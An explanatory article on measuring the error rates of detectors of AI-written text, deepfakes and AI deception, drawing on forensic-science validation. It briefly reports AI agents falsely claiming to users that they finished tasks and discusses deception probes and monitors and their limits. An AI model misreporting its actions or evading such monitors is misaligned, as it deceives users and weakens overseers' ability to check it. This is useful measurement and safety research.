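# Validating human and automated detectors of AI-generated content and AI deception

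## What detectors claim and how their mistakes are counted

Detectors of AI-generated content and AI deception are people or programs that judge whether a text, image or recording came from an AI system, or whether an AI system's output is deceptive. Teachers, editors, courtroom experts and software products all make these judgments, and some of their judgments are wrong. Validating a detector means measuring how often it is wrong on items whose correct answer is already known. Forensic examiners testified about bullets and bite marks for decades before anyone properly measured their error rates. Most of the terms used to measure those rates apply unchanged to software that judges whether an essay is AI-generated.

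### Three claims and the people who make them

The most familiar claim is that AI wrote a text. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, cites a 2025 national survey in which 43% of US public school teachers of grades six to twelve used AI-detection software regularly and another 27% had tried it. Editors use such tools to screen submissions, and Johnston (2026), in *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*, reports on writers who say the tools wrongly flagged their work as AI-generated. Most of these tools are commercial classifiers, such as Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, which take a passage and return a score or a label.

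"Written by AI" can mean that AI contributed to a text at all, or that it produced most of the words. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) points out that the choice of definition changes the label a text gets, whatever the text's actual origin. If a student writes an essay and has a chatbot polish the grammar, flagging the essay is correct under the first definition and a mistake under the second.

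A detector can also claim that somebody synthesised or altered a recording. The traditional detector here is a forensic examiner. Fernández and Flores Báez, in *When Voices Lie*, show one comparison an examiner makes: the pitch of an authentic voice moves steadily, while the pitch in a disputed recording is high and erratic. Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025) expected courts to depend on these experts, but software is also starting to be used. Biometric Update reported that the company Reality Defender was building its deepfake classifier into a product for legal investigators. The same article says a California judge threw out a civil case over a deepfake in September 2025, one of the first such cases on record. Deepfakes are still uncommon in federal courts, according to Starling Lab (2026).

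The remaining claim is that an output already known to come from an AI is deceptive. OpenAI, in the system card for its GPT-5 models, counts a response as deceptive when it misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or actions, for example by reporting that the model finished a task it never finished. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, use a narrower concept, strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome. This excludes plain error and hallucination. Under either definition, truth or falsehood alone does not determine whether a statement is deceptive. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs an automated judge that a false statement is not automatically deceptive, and that a set of true statements can be deceptive if the model selects them to mislead.

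This claim is made for two kinds of program, probes and monitors. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) traces several generations of probes. A monitor is usually another language model that reads what the first one wrote, often including its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Monitors are already in routine use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever the publicly released model uses tools. The card also reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

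### Four outcomes and two error rates

Counting mistakes requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer for each test item, known independently of any detector. Suppose a university has 10,000 essays and knows that AI wrote 1,000 of them. It runs a detector that catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 900 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
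| Human-written | 90 (false positives) | 8,910 (true negatives) | 9,000 |

The false-positive rate is the share of human-written essays that the detector flags, 90 out of 9,000, or 1%. The false-negative rate is the share of AI-written essays that it misses, 100 out of 1,000, or 10%. The share of AI-written essays that it catches, 90%, is called sensitivity, recall or the true-positive rate. Each rate uses counts from only one row of the table.

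A single accuracy figure combines a detector's results on human-written and AI-written essays. This detector is right about 9,810 essays of 10,000, so its accuracy is 98.1%. Now suppose that AI wrote only 100 of the essays. A program that never flags anything would be right about 9,900 of them, an accuracy of 99%, but would identify none of the AI-written essays. The real detector would score slightly lower, with 9,891 right. A claim of 99% accuracy is therefore of little use without both error rates. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report to President Obama by his council of science advisers, treats the false-positive rate and the sensitivity as separate measurements and holds that nobody can assess a method's value as evidence without both. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) adds that outsiders cannot easily check the published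 accuracy of commercial text classifiers, because the claims often rest on private data and a single setting of the product.

False-positive and false-negative rates usually come from different data, and the false-positive rate is much easier to measure because text that is old enough can easily be certified as human. Jabarian and Imas took their human passages from before 2020, and *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked false positives on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed. The 2026 study could not estimate a false-negative rate for its applicants, because no record showed which of the later ones had used AI. GPTZero and Pangram can also label an essay "mixed". Few of the old essays were labeled "AI", but counting "mixed" as AI use raised the false-positive rate, for Pangram by a lot.

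Any measured rate is also an estimate from a limited sample. A detector that makes no false accusations in 100 tries could still reasonably have a true false-positive rate as high as 3%, by PCAST's calculation.

### Thresholds and AUC

Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody picks a threshold above which the score counts as a flag. Raising the threshold can reduce false positives and increase false negatives, but never the reverse. The right threshold depends on how the detector is used. A disciplinary panel will want a high threshold, while a website clearing out fake reviews may be happy with a low one.

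One common procedure is to choose a false-positive rate first and then find the threshold that produces it. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) scored 5,000 human-written abstracts and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores, so that about 50 abstracts score above it. The share of AI text that scores above this threshold is the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. This makes classifiers with different scoring scales comparable, but it guarantees the 1% rate only for text that resembles the abstracts used to set the threshold.

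Researchers also like to summarize a detector's performance with the AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC is a reasonable check of whether the scores contain any signal, but a poor guide to how well a detector performs at the strict thresholds people need when accusations can do serious harm.

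Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentDecept* how far apart the two can be. They gave AI agents everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and had a language model compare each agent's report to the user with the log of its actions. To test probes, they replayed the transcripts of Gemini agents through a smaller open-weight model and trained a linear classifier on that model's activations. The classifier scored each piece of the agent's text, and they used the highest score as the score for the whole run. On 37 runs with false claims and 295 without, the AUC was 0.979, which looks close to perfect.

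At a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 18.9% of the runs with false claims (7 of 37). At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. The low rate at the strictest threshold is compatible with an AUC of 0.979. That AUC means that an average deceptive run still scores below about 2% of the others, or roughly six runs out of 295, and a strict threshold has to be higher than the scores of nearly all of those six.

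Zhang and colleagues set the 1% false-positive rate per turn, a single step of an agent's work, and runs in the benchmark averaged 16 turns. If false alarms occurred independently across turns, 1% per turn would mean at least one false alarm in about 15% of innocent runs. False-positive rates are comparable only when they use the same unit, such as a turn, an essay, or an applicant with several essays. The labels also came from a language model's judgments, so an "error" by the probe here is strictly a disagreement with another detector.

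### Base rates and what a flag is worth

For someone facing an accusation, the likelihood that the detector's flag is right matters much more than the share of human essays it flags. The share of flags that are right is called the positive predictive value. It depends both on the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of AI-written or deceptive items among everything examined.

In the table above, the base rate is 10%, and 900 of the detector's 990 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of 91%. If AI wrote only 1% of the 10,000 essays, the same detector with the same error rates would catch 90 of the 100 AI essays and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 human ones. Only 90 of its 189 flags would be correct, so its positive predictive value would fall to 48%, and most of the flagged students would have written their own work.

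PCAST gives the general formula, a form of Bayes' theorem. Divide the detection rate by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.01 = 90, and call the result B. Let R be the number of human-written items for each AI-written one. Then

positive predictive value = B / (B + R).

With R = 9 this gives 90/99, and with R = 99 it gives 90/189, as before. The formula also shows that when the target is rare, reducing false positives improves the share of correct flags more than catching more of the targets does. In the pile with a 1% base rate, a detector that caught every AI essay but still flagged 1% of human ones would raise that share only from 48% to 50%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to about 65%.

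R is seldom known. A university, for example, usually doesn't know how many of its students used AI. PCAST notes the same problem in criminal trials, where people can hold very different beliefs about the odds before the test.

The same caution applies to deception monitors. OpenAI ran one over a representative set of conversations, and it flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. On an internal dataset, the monitor had a precision (positive predictive value) of 81% and a recall of 84%. If both figures held in live traffic, false alarms and missed cases would nearly cancel, and the true share for o3 would be about 4.6%. But precision depends on the mix of deceptive and honest conversations in the dataset. If deception is rarer in live traffic than in the dataset and the error rates stay the same, a larger part of that 4.8% is false alarms.

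### Whether a method works, and whether it worked here

Good results in a study don't establish that a particular verdict can be trusted. PCAST therefore distinguishes foundational validity from validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if empirical studies have shown it to be repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (different examiners get the same result) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. Validity as applied means that the examiner in a particular case can use the method reliably and did so in that case.

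The two questions require different tests. For methods that depend on human judgement, PCAST asks for black-box studies, in which many examiners judge many items with known ground truth and researchers count the wrong answers, regardless of how the examiners reached them. A proficiency test checks whether a given examiner performs competently. DNA analysis shows why both are necessary. For a sample from one person, the chance of a coincidental match is tiny, but laboratories also mix up and contaminate samples, and these failures may be hundreds of times more common than coincidental matches. Passing a test on an easy task, such as analysing DNA from one person, also does not show that an analyst can do a harder one, such as analysing a mixture from several people.

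A classifier needs to be checked in the version, at the threshold and on the kind of material it will be used with. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its detectors' thresholds to give a 1% false-positive rate on benchmark human text, but the rates were above 1% on web pages that served as human controls. Some of the excess may be machine text among the controls, which the method counts as error. But the false positives also clustered within particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detectors. Similarly, a school that uses a detector on lab reports or three-sentence answers doesn't know the false-positive rate for that material until it checks the product on work it knows its own students wrote.

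Measuring the error rates of a detector of strategic deception requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that the field does not yet have such examples. If they are right, researchers cannot yet establish even foundational validity for these detectors.

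## The case for holding AI detectors to forensic standards

The argument for testing AI detectors as strictly as forensic methods runs as follows:

1. Training, experience and confidence do not show that a detector is accurate. Only tests with known answers do.
2. Examiners in several forensic disciplines testified for decades without such tests, and serious errors appeared when someone checked.
3. People use the verdicts of AI detectors in similar ways, often on the strength of the makers' own accuracy figures.
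4. AI detectors therefore need comparable validation.

The forensic history is well documented, but its comparison with AI detectors is more open to dispute because a classifier differs from a fingerprint examiner in ways that matter for testing.

### Why experience does not show accuracy

A former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit testified that the bureau had an error rate of one in every 11 million cases, because it had made about 11 million identifications over 11 years and knew of one mistake. PCAST points out that this assumes every mistake had come to light. Long experience of casework can make people more confident without making them more accurate, because casework rarely reveals the right answer. An examiner who wrongly matches a print to a suspect may never hear about it, and will remember the case as a success.

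Forensic examiners' estimates of their own error rates vary widely. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes an earlier survey of 183 forensic examiners by Murrie and colleagues. Some said a false positive was impossible, while others put the rate for pattern evidence at one in two. When asked where their estimate came from, 79% could not cite a source, and only 12 examiners could name a specific article or study.

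Some disciplines built this reliance on experience into their rules. PCAST quotes a leading textbook on footwear evidence that allows a positive identification from a single mark, as long as an experienced examiner believes the mark would not recur on another shoe. PCAST does not accept certification, accreditation or a code of ethics as evidence of accuracy, since pseudosciences have these too.

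Experience can still be valuable, but showing this requires a test with known answers. In an Australian study that used such a test, 37 fingerprint experts did much better than 37 novices at judging whether pairs of prints matched.

Proving that two things differ also doesn't validate a method for telling them apart. One researcher took 39 pairs of the same model of running shoe, all worn by one runner, and found small differences between their carefully made prints. PCAST objected that nobody doubted the shoes differed; the question was whether an examiner could tell them apart from the marks found at a crime scene. The same objection applies to AI text. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) reviews studies in which language models' imitations of an author remained statistically distinguishable from the author's real work. Those differences make detection possible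 in principle, but they don't establish how often a particular product is wrong about student essays.

### What PCAST counts as a proper test

PCAST asks for black-box studies of methods that it calls subjective, where the examiner decides which features matter and how much similarity is enough. Researchers can check an objective method, such as DNA analysis of a sample from one person, step by step, but the steps of a subjective method are in the examiner's head. PCAST sets six criteria for these validation studies:

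1. The study uses many examiners and a large collection of samples, which resemble real casework in quality and come from the relevant populations.
2. Neither the examiners nor the people they deal with have any information about the correct answers.
3. The researchers fix the design and the analysis in advance, and do not change them after seeing the results.
4. People or organisations with no stake in the outcome run or oversee the study.
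5. Other scientists can examine the data, software and results.
6. Several separate groups conduct studies and reach similar conclusions.

The ban on changing the analysis afterwards can make a large difference to the reported error rate. In a fingerprint study by the Miami-Dade police, examiners made 42 false identifications in 995 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, a rate of 4.2%. The researchers thought that 35 of the 42 were probably clerical errors, but could not be sure. Leaving those out would cut the rate to 0.7%. PCAST kept them in, which seems right, since a clerical error can also lead to a wrongful conviction.

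### What people found when they checked

DNA analysis let investigators check older forensic methods against a much better one. By 2016, DNA re-examination had exonerated 342 defendants in the United States, and reviews found that many of the convictions had relied in part on faulty testimony about hair, bullets, bite marks and similar evidence. In 2009 the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States*. It concluded that courts were admitting much forensic evidence "without any meaningful scientific validation", and named bite marks and firearms as examples. It also concluded that the problems were systemic and not limited to a few bad analysts or laboratories.

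FBI examiners used to compare hairs under a microscope and testify about whether they matched. In 2002, FBI scientists used mitochondrial DNA to re-examine 170 samples from old cases. Examiners had found the hairs indistinguishable in 80 of those cases, but the DNA showed that the hairs came from different people in 9 of the 80 (11%). This 11% is the share of matches that were wrong, not a false-positive rate.

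In 2012, the Justice Department and the FBI began a separate review of examiners' testimony in more than 3,000 cases involving hair comparison. The first results, released in 2015, showed that FBI examiners had given scientifically invalid testimony in more than 95% of the cases where prosecutors used their testimony against a defendant at trial. This figure measures how often examiners claimed more than the science supported, not how often their matches were wrong. Such claims can mislead a jury even when the match is correct.

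The evidence for bite-mark analysis is much worse. The American Board of Forensic Odontology showed photographs of 100 injuries to analysts it had certified. It asked three questions that come before identifying the biter: whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite mark, and whether distinct tooth marks were visible. Among the 38 analysts who finished, at least 90% agreed on all three questions in only 8 of the 100 cases.

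A 2010 study tested whether examiners could identify who made a bite mark. The researchers made 18 bite marks in live pigs with a machine fitted with the teeth of three people, A, B and D. They gave 29 examiners the dental records of A, B and C, and allowed "none of the above" as an answer. For marks made by D, board-certified examiners wrongly named A, B or C 17% of the time. Leaving out D's records mattered because examiners can do well just by picking the closest match when the biter is always among the options. Several other bite-mark studies had this flaw, but most of the studies PCAST reviewed still had false-positive rates above 10%.

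A 1984 study of 397 bites in wax put the chance of two people's teeth matching at less than one in six trillion. The calculation assumed, without evidence, that the 12 measurements used were independent of each other. Other researchers later scanned 344 dental casts. Under that assumption, the odds of finding even one five-tooth match among them were less than one in a million, but the researchers found 32.

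Examiners had used fingerprints for more than a century, and as late as 1984 a Justice Department publication called the method infallible. After the 2009 report, FBI scientists and their collaborators measured how often examiners were wrong. *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from a set of 744. Each pair consisted of a latent print (the kind left on an object) and a known print. Both prints came from the same person in 520 pairs and from different people in 224. To make the non-matching pairs hard, the researchers searched a database holding the prints of 58 million people and chose known prints that closely resembled the latent ones.

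The examiners made 6 false identifications in 3,628 conclusive comparisons of prints from different people, a false-positive rate of 0.17%, or 1 in 604. PCAST calculated that the true rate could reasonably be as high as 1 in 306. The examiners' false-negative rate was much higher, at 7.5%.

Fingerprint examiners claimed to be infallible without proper evidence, and the FBI misidentified a print in the 2004 Madrid bombing investigation. But when researchers eventually tested fingerprint examiners, most were quite accurate. An untested method therefore has an unknown error rate, which may be low or high. Fingerprint and bite-mark examiners were both experienced and confident, so nobody could have known before testing that the first group would do well and the second badly.

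### The Justice Department's reply

The US Department of Justice rejected much of this in a statement that cites court rulings as late as November 2020. The department accepts that every method has an error rate above zero. Its main objections are that examiners do not make measurements, that PCAST's criteria are too rigid, and that error rates from black-box studies do not apply to other examiners and cases.

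The department argues that PCAST was wrong to treat examiners' work as a branch of measurement science, because examiners compare patterns by eye and report their conclusions in words. The department may be right about the definition, but this matters little because researchers can still count how often a conclusion such as "same source" is wrong.

The objection about rigidity is stronger. The department concedes that "none of these criteria standing alone are novel or controversial", but denies that a study must meet all six to count. It cites guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which allows several kinds of study for medical devices, and the international standard for testing laboratories, which lets the laboratory choose the design. It also cites the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which argued that studies with different weaknesses can together support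 a conclusion that none could support alone. OSAC's *Response to the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)* (2016), from a committee made up mostly of firearms examiners, similarly objects that PCAST rejected useful studies.

PCAST was more flexible than the department suggests. It accepted fingerprint analysis as valid based on two black-box studies, one by the FBI Laboratory and one by a police department. Both organisations employ fingerprint examiners, and PCAST acknowledged that the FBI study did not involve third parties with no stake in the outcome.

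Most of the department's alternatives also involve known answers. The department quotes Australia's laboratory accreditation body, which considers a subjective method valid if the examiner "repeatedly obtains correct results for positive and negative known tests", a smaller version of what PCAST wants. The British code it cites includes confirmation by a second examiner, which doesn't require known answers, but two examiners can agree and both be wrong, especially on a hard comparison. Combining imperfect studies is reasonable if their flaws differ, but adding more studies doesn't help if they all share a flaw that hides false positives, as several bite-mark studies did.

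The department is right that an average error rate can mislead, because rates depend on the difficulty of the comparison, the skill of the examiner, and whether examiners know they are being tested. Five of the 169 examiners in the FBI study made all six false identifications, so the average describes hardly any of them well. But this variation is a reason for more testing, on material closer to the case at hand, and it doesn't show that casework produces fewer errors than the studies did. PCAST notes that the rate in real cases could be higher, because examiners may see information that biases them.

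One piece of the department's evidence is weaker than it sounds. The department says that second examiners working under unbiased conditions detected all the false positives in the Miami-Dade fingerprint study, which had 42. According to the department's footnote, the researchers sent only 17 of the 42 to second examiners and got 15 responses, of which 13 were disagreements with the identification and 2 were inconclusive. These results are encouraging, but no second examiner reported on the other 27 errors.

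In *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity*, Quigley-McBride and Blackall (2025) make a different criticism, that black-box studies prove less than PCAST supposed. Fingerprint examiners follow the same general steps but have no common rule for how many matching features are enough, so a measured error rate reflects an undefined mix of personal methods. False-positive rates in the studies they review range from under 1% to about 18%, and it is unclear how much of that spread comes from differences in procedure.

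Accuracy claims still need to be tested on cases with known answers, but these tests need not all be large black-box studies, and passing one such study doesn't settle whether a claim is true.

### How similar the use of AI detectors is

AI detection resembles forensic practice in that teachers and editors already act on verdicts about AI writing, and someone wrongly accused may find it hard to disprove the verdict. Courts have seen few deepfake disputes so far, so the comparison with criminal trials is mostly about cases that may arise later. A failed course or a rejected manuscript is also a serious penalty, but a much lighter one than twenty years in prison.

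There is less evidence that people rely on the makers' own figures. Jabarian and Imas complain that the data are private, which makes the makers' claims hard to check but doesn't show how many teachers or editors base decisions on them. The reliance is clearer for deception monitors. OpenAI tested its own monitor, so on the published evidence the monitor doesn't meet PCAST's criterion that testers have no stake in the outcome.

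The forensic comparison clearly applies to people who judge AI content by eye. A teacher who decides that an essay "sounds like ChatGPT" is making a subjective judgement and often never learns whether it was correct. Fingerprint examiners were in the same position before 2011, except that they had formal training.

### Where classifiers differ from examiners

PCAST preferred automated methods to human judgement because they tend to be more accurate and consistent, but it still wanted them tested, and the same standard should apply to AI classifiers. Some laboratories use programs to interpret DNA mixtures from several people. PCAST accepted these programs only for the conditions that published studies covered, which were mixtures of up to three people with at least 20% of the DNA coming from the smallest contributor. For four-person mixtures, the published tests of two leading programs used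 between 2 and 17 distinct mixtures each, whereas medical geneticists would typically use hundreds. PCAST also wanted researchers unconnected with the developers to take part in further studies. Independent testing is arguably more important for AI classifiers than for DNA software, because researchers can't easily check a neural network's reasoning one step at a time.

Classifiers are easier to test than people in some ways. A given version at a given threshold is a fixed procedure, so its error rate describes a definite method, and the complaint about undefined personal methods does not apply. It will also normally give the same text the same score twice, whereas people are less consistent. When 75 of the FBI study's examiners re-examined some of their pairs about seven months later, they changed 10 to 15% of their conclusive answers.

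Consistency can also be a disadvantage. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) report that when examiners were retested on four of their false identifications, they repeated none of them. A second look, or a second examiner, has a fair chance of catching that kind of mistake. A classifier will make the same mistake every time it is given the same essay, at every school using that version. Its errors can also fall repeatedly on the same kinds of people. Mikros notes high false-positive rates for non-native English writers, which is a good reason to apply PCAST's demand for samples from the relevant populations.

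The greatest advantage of automated detectors is that they are cheap to test. A true error rate of 3% is still possible after 100 tests without an error. By the same arithmetic, showing that a false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 genuine items, all classified correctly. At 100 comparisons each, as in the FBI study, that would take 300 examiners, whereas a program could score 30,000 old essays quickly. Detector makers therefore have less excuse than forensic laboratories for not knowing their error rates, although a huge sample of the wrong kind of text would still give a wrong estimate.

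The differences that count against classifiers mostly concern how long their measured error rates stay accurate. When a company updates its detector, the old error rates no longer describe the version in use. Language models also change, whereas human fingerprints are the same as they were in 2011. Mikros cites a study of Japanese text in which a newer OpenAI model wrote more like a human than an older one. A new language model mainly affects the false-negative rate. For a fixed version of a classifier, the false-positive rate should stay accurate for longer, because it depends on how people write, which probably changes more slowly.

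A person who wants to pass off AI text as their own can also alter it until a detector stops flagging it. A burglar can wear gloves, but he can't make his fingerprints resemble someone else's. Mikros counts detectors' vulnerability to such alterations among the main limits of current tools. A false-negative rate measured on unaltered AI text is a poor guide to how often a detector will miss text from people trying to avoid detection.

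Despite these differences, AI detectors need comparable validation wherever a verdict can seriously harm someone, but copying the forensic model exactly would not be enough. Quigley-McBride and Blackall count only one more black-box study of fingerprint examiners since PCAST's report, and the 2011 results are still among the main evidence for the whole field, which is too little even for fingerprints. For a text classifier, a study that old would predate both the product and the language models it is supposed to detect.

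## Establishing who or what made a text, image or recording

When the ground truth, the answer key of a validation study, is wrong, a detector's correct answer is counted as an error. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 essays that they believe people wrote, but AI wrote 50 of them. A perfect detector will flag those 50 and have a measured false-positive rate of 5%. A worse detector that flags none of the essays will have a measured rate of 0%.

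Using another detector's verdicts as the answer key doesn't solve this problem. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 news articles from November 2026, using the verdicts of Pangram 4.1 as the key. Pangram labelled 188 articles as AI and 812 as human. One detector flagged all 188 as AI, along with 5% of the 812, about 41 articles. Those 41 are disagreements with Pangram and not necessarily errors, as with disagreements over the language-model labels in *AgentDecept*. Proficiency tests that score examiners against their colleagues' consensus have the same weakness.

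### Text from before ChatGPT

The safest samples of human writing are older than ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* used 34,925 abstracts that the journal PNAS published between 2009 and 2018. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* assumed that none of its 2022 applicants had used a language model, though their applications were due one day after ChatGPT came out.

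In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, flagged none of 200 human-written texts from before 2022 as AI-generated. This result is consistent with an actual false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

An old date makes it very likely that a person wrote the text, but it doesn't make the test fair. Developers also train detectors on old public text, and a detector may do better on passages from its own training data. The PNAS study kept the abstracts it used to set thresholds out of its detectors' training data, but outsiders usually can't check whether a commercial detector was trained on the test texts. If all the human texts are old and all the AI texts are new, a detector can also succeed by relying on dates. *Frontier models need only one text* tests for this by changing every year mentioned in 190 documents to 2026 and comparing how many verdicts switch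 with how many switch when the unchanged text is run again.

The AI-generated texts in a benchmark can be correctly labeled and still be unrealistic. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) reports 13,261 tell-tale openings in one benchmark's output from Claude-instant and 1,703 refusals in its output from Google's PaLM. A detector could score well by spotting phrases that a student would delete. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, argue more generally that a high benchmark score only shows that a detector can separate two collections of text, which may also differ in genre, topic or length. Their own classifiers did well on the benchmark they were trained on and much worse on others.

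### Whether people now write more like AI

If people have picked up the habits of chatbots, a false-positive rate from 2015 text may be too low for unassisted writing today.

Speech offers the cleanest evidence that people have adopted chatbots' vocabulary, because nobody pastes a chatbot's words into an unscripted conversation. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024, since extended) tracked how often words that ChatGPT overuses were spoken in podcasts. It used other words with a similar earlier history to estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected. It later fell below the expected level, while "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained elevated.

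They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After a three-minute break, the participants described new pictures without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a moderate rise in AI-associated words across 22 million words of podcast conversation, and no significant change in their synonyms. They leave the cause open, because many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. They note a much sharper rise in written text, and think most of it probably comes from people using AI to write. This makes written evidence hard to interpret. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found such words becoming more common in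 news writing in most of the languages it covered, but AI may have written some of that news.

The changes in speech are real but small in absolute terms. "Surpass" more than doubled in Anderson and colleagues' podcasts, from about 1.5 to 3.5 uses per million words, but at that rate a 1,000-word essay has roughly a 1 in 280 chance of containing it. Even in science, where many authors use AI directly, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found a shift in only slightly over a thousand words. In a randomised trial in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays by people who only consulted a model for advice stayed closer to unassisted essays than to AI-generated ones. Borrowed vocabulary alone therefore seems unlikely to turn many human essays into false positives. Sentence structure and organisation could affect a classifier more, but the podcast studies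 didn't measure them.

### What flags on recent abstracts mean

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, and ran Pangram and GPTZero on them at a threshold of 0.5. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013–2015. Of the 336 from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%.

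Karr and colleagues call the recent figures flag rates, not false-positive rates, because they don't know how the authors wrote those abstracts. Some authors probably used AI, in which case the flags on their work are correct. Others may have written without AI in a style that now resembles AI writing.

Some of their other results help narrow this down. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash polish every abstract, and Pangram flagged 80.1% of the polished recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 48.5%. If the detectors never flag unassisted writing, and authors' own AI polishing is as detectable as Gemini's, then Pangram's 14.9% flag rate on the original recent abstracts implies that authors had polished 18.6% of them with AI (0.149 / 0.801). GPTZero's 8.9% flag rate implies 18.4% (0.089 / 0.485). These results are nearly the same even though the detectors have very different sensitivities, and they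 are in line with other estimates. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that authors had processed at least 13.5% of 2024 PubMed abstracts with a language model.

This suggests that most of the flags are correct but doesn't prove it, since human writing that had drifted towards AI style could raise both flag rates in the same way. The same calculation implies AI polishing of 26–29% of theology abstracts and 14–17% of computer science ones, yet *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* found the strongest traces of AI vocabulary in computer science. Theologians may use AI more, or the detectors may be wrong about their abstracts more often. With about 80 recent abstracts per field, it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

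### What counts as AI-generated

A text's label also depends on the definition of "AI-generated". Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, writes this as Y = g(Z), where Z is the document's full history, g is the labelling rule, and Y is the resulting label, "human" or "AI". A detector predicts Y from the finished text. It can be very accurate and still be useless to a school whose rule differs from g.

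Karr and colleagues' results show how much the rule matters. For each older paper they had the human abstract, the version that Gemini polished, and a new abstract that Gemini wrote from the article. Pangram flagged none of the first group, 64.4% of the second and 97.4% of the third. Those percentages give the following error rates for the same 918 texts and the same verdicts:

| A text is AI-generated if | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
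|---|---|---|
| AI reworded or wrote it | 0 of 306 (0%) | 117 of 612 (19%) |
| AI wrote it from scratch | 197 of 612 (32%) | 8 of 306 (3%) |
| AI supplied the ideas | 495 of 918 (54%) | no AI-generated items |

Karr and colleagues would object to the second row because they use "false-positive rate" only for human text that no AI has touched. But a university that permits AI polishing would have to count flags on polished text as errors. The 32% depends on half of the "human" texts being polished. Gemini was told to make the abstract sound better, which allows more than correcting grammar, so the figures may not apply to lighter help.

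Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues (2025), in *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text*, tested smaller changes by having language models polish about 10% of each of 400 Arabic articles from 2020 or earlier. Originality.AI's false-positive rate was 8% on the original articles and 88% after polishing by either of two models. If the polished articles are classified as AI-generated instead of human-written, 88% is a respectable detection rate.

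If a person replaces every sentence of a chatbot's essay, the words are human but the argument and structure may not be. *Frontier models need only one text* separates this case from human ideas in AI prose, which seems wise because a detector that responds to wording is unlikely to find a borrowed argument. Editing can also change a detector's score without changing who had the ideas. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents before and after professional editing. Some detectors gave the edited versions lower AI scores and others gave them higher ones.

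Machine-translated text is hard to label as human or machine-made. If a researcher writes a paper in Korean and translates it with software, the software chooses the English words, but the researcher did the thinking. People were using machine translation well before 2022, so even older samples labeled as human may contain some machine-produced wording.

Images and recordings need the same decisions. A phone may combine several exposures, sharpen faces and remove noise before its owner sees the picture. If any AI processing counts, a large share of phone photos are positives. If only pictures showing something that wasn't there count, most are negatives, but a photo in which the software invented detail on a distant sign could be a positive. A real video with a cloned voice needs at least two labels, one for the picture and one for the sound. If its only label is "fake", a detector that examines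 only faces would be marked wrong for correctly finding nothing amiss, and marked right if it wrongly flagged the face.

### What an item can reveal about its origin

A text, image or recording may not contain enough information to show who or what made it. If a person and a chatbot both write "The results were not statistically significant," the two copies have different origins, but no detector can tell them apart. The answer key for testing a detector should therefore come from records of how people or programs made the items, not from inspecting them. Labels for deception raise the further problem of establishing what a model was trying to do.

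There is a mathematical limit on how well any detector can do from the text alone. It depends on the total-variation distance between human and AI text:

TV = ½ × Σ |P_A(x) − P_H(x)|

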